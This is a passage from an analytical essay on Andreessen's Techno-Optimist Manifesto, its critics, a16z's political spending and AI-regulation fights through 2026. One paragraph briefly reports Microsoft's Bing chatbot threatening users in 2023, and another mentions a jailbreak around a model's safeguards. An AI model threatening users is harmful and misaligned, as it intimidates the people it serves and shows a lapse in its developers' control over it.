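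Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy" (rule by a few). Thousands of members can't meet to settle every question, so they appoint officials. The officials gain experience and inside knowledge, and they control the organisation's money and newspapers. Most members don't have the time or inclination to check on them. Eventually the officials become very hard to replace and start to put their own positions ahead of the members' aims.

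Andreessen told The Free Press in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that he had found the law in Burnham's *The Machiavellians*. His version focuses on one step, that small groups can organise and large ones can't. The step has some merit, since six union leaders make only 15 pairs who have to get along, while 25,000 members make about 312 million. Andreessen concludes from this step that an organised minority has ruled every society in history, and that "democracy is fake".

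That conclusion depends on what Andreessen means by democracy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Michels was asking whether direct government by the people had ever existed. Michels's argument makes direct government unlikely in a large country. But most people who call the United States a democracy mean that citizens can choose and remove their rulers, which they can do even if only a few people rule at a time. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, another of the manifesto's patron saints, defined democracy similarly in 1942, as a system in which leaders compete for the people's vote.

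The law also has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union whose members had formed two lasting parties and regularly voted officers out. Andreessen is therefore wrong that domination by one boss is "the story of every union". Organised opposition can keep leaders replaceable, and a national democracy with more than one party has such opposition too.

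Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen’s Manifesto for Rule by the Few* (2025) argues that Andreessen distorts Michels to justify putting Silicon Valley's "builders" in charge, and that his reasoning echoes Mussolini's. Andreessen had told Fridman that the Italian thinkers Burnham wrote about were "not like a Mussolini thing". Michels published his book before fascism existed, but he joined Mussolini's party in the 1920s. Michels's later politics can't show whether his iron law of oligarchy is true or what Andreessen wants to do with it.

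Much of the Fridman interview is evidence against Jacobin's reading. Andreessen describes the classic division of governments into rule by the many, the few and the one without saying which is good or bad. He argues that people must recognise that an elite always rules if they are to "maintain any shred of freedom", and he praises the American founders for dividing power among elites. He explains that two-year terms make the House very responsive to the people, while six-year terms partly shield the Senate from the passions of the moment, and he doubts that anyone would trade this system for another. His first remedy for what he regards as government censorship is to elect different people. He does strongly oppose direct democracy, and calls California's ballot propositions a catastrophe. He would presumably object to settling AI policy by popular vote, but many supporters of representative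 government would agree with him.

Andreessen is less careful in The Free Press, where he calls it a myth that elites are "voted in and out", yet celebrates an election in which voters had just removed a government he disliked. Perhaps he means that voters can exchange one elite for another but can't do without one. When the interviewer, Bari Weiss, asked whether he was a turncoat or had left a corrupt old oligarchy for a new one, he answered, "Both." With that answer, he accepts that he has taken a side in elite rule and is no longer only describing it. But he also says that an elite may serve the population well or badly, and he doesn't claim that the new one should be free of elections.

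Later in the Fridman interview, Andreessen makes a more worrying comparison. He describes American politics as a sandwich, with the president on one side, the people on the other, and an oligarchy of Congress and permanent bureaucrats in the middle. He thinks the president and the people can unite against the middle. But the people elect Congress too, and leaders who want more power often claim to speak for the people against the legislature. Andreessen's view here is closer to the pattern in *The Reactionary Spirit* than anything in the manifesto is.

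Andreessen was discussing cuts to federal spending, staff and regulation, which he argued would comply with Supreme Court decisions against rules that Congress had never passed. Within a few minutes, he treated Congress both as the proper source of law and as part of the oligarchy to overcome. A pause on AI would have to come from Congress, and the first description implies that he should accept it, while the second implies that he should not.

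## How have Andreessen and other techno-optimists answered the critics?

Searches found no reply to Beauchamp by name from Andreessen or any other techno-optimist. But they have answered similar criticism from others, mainly that the manifesto ignores the harm technology can do and leaves the public little say in it.

Andreessen defended the manifesto on 21 October 2023, five days after it came out, when he and his business partner took questions from Twitter users on a podcast. *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) discussed how technology can raise the quality of life and "uplift marginalized communities", according to their firm's summary. That answers anyone who thinks he wants progress only for founders and investors, but not the complaint that he leaves voters out, since people can benefit from a decision they had no part in.

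Andreessen also gave an interview to James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*. In his introduction to the transcript, published in Faster, Please! as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis wrote that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with. Pethokoukis, an admirer, and Horowitz, a business partner, were unlikely to press Andreessen very hard. Andreessen and Horowitz evidently still stand by the essay, since their firm reissued the podcast in January 2026 as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

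Part of the hostile reaction was to Andreessen's tone. About a day after he posted the manifesto, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed similar subjects at a Wall Street Journal conference. Fortune (2023) found that Altman's comments often differed little from Andreessen's in substance but caused far less outcry. For instance, Altman said that a basic income was "not enough", while Andreessen had written that it would turn people into zoo animals farmed by the state. But some readers objected to Andreessen listing safety work as an enemy, and a gentler tone wouldn't have satisfied them.

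### A techno-optimism that needs government

The economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto within days, as a blast of enthusiasm that could end the gloom of the 2010s. He then explained what he himself means by the term in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He distinguishes the belief that much useful technology remains to be found from the belief that new technology will make the world better. People can hold either belief passively or actively:

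| Belief | Passive version | Active version |
|---|---|---|
| Much useful technology remains to be found | Discovery will continue whatever people do. | Discovery will continue if people choose the right policies. |
| New technology will make the world better | It will improve life whatever people do. | It will improve life if people choose the right policies. |

Smith holds both beliefs with reservations, mostly in their active versions. Andreessen is an active optimist about discovery, since he wants a deliberate push for it. He is closer to a passive optimist about the benefits, which he expects markets and further technology to deliver.

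Smith agrees with Andreessen that most of an innovation's value goes to people other than the innovator, but he draws the economist's conclusion that markets will produce too little innovation. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would bring society $100 million in benefits. If its inventor keeps 2 percent, the estimate Andreessen cites, the project earns $2 million and no profit-seeking company will pay for it. Smith therefore wants governments to fund research and to reward inventors through patents and tax credits.

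Smith removes several items from Andreessen's list of enemies. He removes statism because public money helped produce the internet, nuclear power and the Covid vaccines. He also thinks bureaucracy can be useful. The US National Environmental Policy Act lets private citizens delay building projects in court for years, and Smith thinks the alternative is a competent agency that can quickly decide whether a project obeys environmental law. He even defends some monopolies, because Bell Labs and Google could afford research that would mostly profit other companies.

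Smith agrees with Andreessen that de-growth is an enemy, but not that sustainability is. He imagines a small band of people who live off a grove of fruit trees and learn to cook and eat the seeds. They eat better for a while, until the trees die out with no seedlings to replace them. They could give up cooking seeds, but Smith would rather they learned to plant some and eat the rest. Technology causes the problem here and then solves it, as Andreessen says it always can, but in Smith's example somebody has to notice the missing seedlings in time.

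Smith's most important departure from Andreessen is over who decides how technology is used. He argues that technology gives a society more choices, and that which of them it makes "is up to society". The United States and China, for example, have the same networked cameras but have used them very differently. He credits labour, consumer and environmental regulations with making factories tolerable and cars and meat safe. This is a better answer than anything in the manifesto to the charge that techno-optimism has no place for democratic decisions.

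Smith is less clear about whether a society may decline to build a technology at all. He criticises scientists who refuse to build one because they don't trust society to use it well. His principle seems to allow a pause ordered by an elected legislature, since society would then be making the choice, even if he would think it unwise. He also says that innovators put power in society's hands and not their own, which is doubtful when a successful founder can use the proceeds to influence elections. Smith admits that his optimism depends on societies eventually choosing to respect individual freedom, and that China's digital surveillance is a serious challenge to that optimism.

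### AI as the exception

Other sympathetic readers accept most of Andreessen's case but reject his conclusions about AI. Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, went through about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with about 84 percent of them. His main objection was to Andreessen's dismissal of existential risk from AI. The score shows how much the two agree on, but it gives every statement equal weight. Someone who disputed only the statement that AI poses no serious danger would agree with 107 of the 108 and could still reject the claim that slowing AI is a form of murder.

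The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already challenged Andreessen on that point in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023), a response to the June essay. Patel agreed that technology has greatly improved human life, that regulation often backfires and that people exaggerate some of AI's risks. But he objected that Andreessen never addresses the worry that people may fail to control AI systems as capable as themselves, and instead questions the motives of those who worry.

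Andreessen dismisses the worry on the grounds that AI is only code that people write and control. Describing AI as code that people write is misleading. Engineers write the program that trains a language model, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the training process adjusts, and nobody chooses them one by one. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, which nobody at Microsoft had intended. The threats were far from a danger to humanity, but they showed that people can own a system and still fail to control what it does. Patel's objection concerns the facts about AI, however, and leaves open who should decide what to do about them.

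Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to the manifesto with an essay that Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) begins by agreeing with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm. But he considers AI fundamentally different from earlier inventions, because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses human beings and displaces them. He proposes "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

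Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves ahead of those that help people attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools for checking disputed claims online. He also prefers defence for a political reason, which is that small communities that can easily defend themselves have less need for a powerful protector who may turn on them.

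This partly avoids the trade-off behind Andreessen's "murder" argument, between saving lives sooner and preventing a catastrophe. Better vaccines save lives now and also lower the chance that an engineered disease kills millions. Some of the trade-off remains because many technologies serve both attack and defence (software that finds security flaws is useful to thieves as well as to the system's owners), and because defences may come too late if AI advances much faster than they do.

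Buterin, as quoted in Unchained, also criticises both accelerationists and their opponents for plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". Unchained's columnist, who considers both factions ultimately authoritarian, thought the "d" might as well stand for "democratic". Decentralised power and democratic power can conflict, though. Strong encryption that protects a dissident from a dictator also protects a criminal from a court that voters support. Buterin addresses the fear of rule by a technological elite more fully than the question of whether a majority may overrule technologists.

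a16z has since given him a hearing. It hosted a debate on who controls AI acceleration between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder behind the @BasedBeffJezos account.

### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

Andreessen's conduct since 2023 is also a kind of answer, because it shows what he was prepared to do for his ideas. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Later that month they endorsed Donald Trump for president on their podcast, saying they would support any candidate who shared their agenda.

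Cryptocurrency was one. They described themselves as the world's largest investors in it and accused Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, of campaigning against it.

AI was another. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Horowitz compared the order to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that couldn't be controlled at 500 miles an hour. He wanted to regulate problems once they appeared. That is sensible for dangers like car crashes, which happen one at a time and leave survivors who can learn from them, but not for a catastrophe that nobody survives. The comparison also exaggerates Biden's order, which outlawed no models. Its main requirement for developers of the largest ones was to tell the government about their training and safety tests.

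The remaining reason was Biden's proposed minimum tax of 25 percent on households worth more than $100 million, which would count the rise in value of assets they hadn't sold. Andreessen called this "the final straw". A founder with shares worth $200 million on paper that can't yet be traded might owe tens of millions of dollars without having the cash. Biden's plan did let people whose wealth was mostly in such assets postpone the tax for an extra charge. The tax would presumably have applied to Andreessen too.

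In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that none of these was the real reason and that they wanted access to power. He quotes them complaining that they had tried and failed to meet Biden and that Gensler had ignored at least half a dozen requests, then happily describing a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club. The quotations show that access mattered to them, but they don't support Masnick's much stronger claim that the two were embracing "the fascism of it all". Lobbyists of every persuasion want meetings, and these two still disliked Biden's policies after meeting his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary.

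The three reasons don't show whether they acted from business interest or ideology, because a crypto investor and a sincere opponent of regulation would want the same things on all three. Andreessen's own theory makes the motives even harder to separate. If markets are "inherently philanthropic", then a policy that is good for his investments is usually good for everyone, and he would have no reason to ask whether he was pursuing his own interest or the public's. Trade is a better test, because business interest and free-market principle were less closely aligned. Trump campaigned on tariffs, while the manifesto relies on David Ricardo, the classic defender of free trade. Andreessen supported Trump anyway, so free-market principle alone can't explain his choice. The most likely explanation is that he had both motives and gave most weight to the issues that affected his industry.

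### Trump in office and the 2026 midterms

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. a16z then turned much of its attention to the states, which had begun to pass their own AI laws. The firm wants a single national standard, and it generally prefers laws against harmful uses of AI to rules on how companies develop it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that a16z had pushed for, directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Supporters of a national standard can reasonably say that fifty sets of rules burden small companies, but the order used executive action to pursue an aim that the Senate had just rejected almost unanimously.

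In an essay on the "precautionary empire", a16z says it built its political programme to defend start-ups from advocacy groups whose work, in its view, often protects established companies. The essay revives Andreessen's "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", though a16z, as an investor, could also be suspected of self-interest. Masnick thinks Andreessen's years on Meta's board make his defence of small companies unconvincing.

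By 2026 other writers were pointing out that Trump had begun to slow AI himself. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) made this complaint in May, and events in June strengthened it. Amazon warned the government of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut off access to both, according to Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026). The administration also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT 5.6, Masnick writes. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied e/acc's own insult, "decel," to the president.

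These controls went further than Biden's order, so a consistent accelerationist should have objected at least as loudly. Masnick heard only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz, which isn't quite fair to Andreessen's views on regulation in general. On the day Masnick's article came out, a16z posted *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation in which Andreessen blamed regulation and other policy choices for many of the biggest barriers to progress. Coinlive also describes a long satirical post in which he mocked both sides of the debate over AI regulation and joked that today's regulators would have banned horse-drawn carriages. But he didn't protest Trump's controls by name in either one. He may have complained in private, as people with access often do, but in public he criticized Biden much more harshly for doing less.

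The firm's allies then did badly with voters. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the November 2026 midterm elections, a total that covers many donors besides a16z. Most of the races were in safe seats, but the groups' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) notes that they went undefeated only in races their candidates were always going to win.

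Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, as did the groups' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026), anger over data centres and fear of AI helped the Democrats, and some technology leaders were planning a dramatic change of strategy. Spending on this scale gives a few investors far more influence than an ordinary voter has, but it is still an attempt to win elections, and in this case it mostly failed.

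### The laboratories ask to slow down

In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company opposed the manifesto's position on AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He therefore accepts the premise behind Andreessen's charge of murder, that people die when AI is delayed. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concludes that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He fears loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Axios reported in December that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed his call.

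Amodei set out principles for legislation in a second essay on 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as:

- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators with the access of employees
- a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a slower pace at the frontier

Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this is too timid, as he writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years.

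Searches found no reply from Andreessen to either of Amodei's essays. a16z has released a podcast episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*, with Eddy Lazzarin, but Amodei opposes a pause too. The best guide to Andreessen's view is probably his July 2023 argument that large AI companies "want a government-protected cartel", as Fortune (2023) reported. He reasoned that start-ups can't compete if every AI developer needs fleets of lawyers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, similarly called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

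The charge has some force, because Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead and rules that slow everyone could help them stay there. But Amodei's proposals would apply to companies at the frontier, which already spend billions of dollars, so a start-up that builds products on existing models might avoid most of the cost. Legislators could also exempt small developers.
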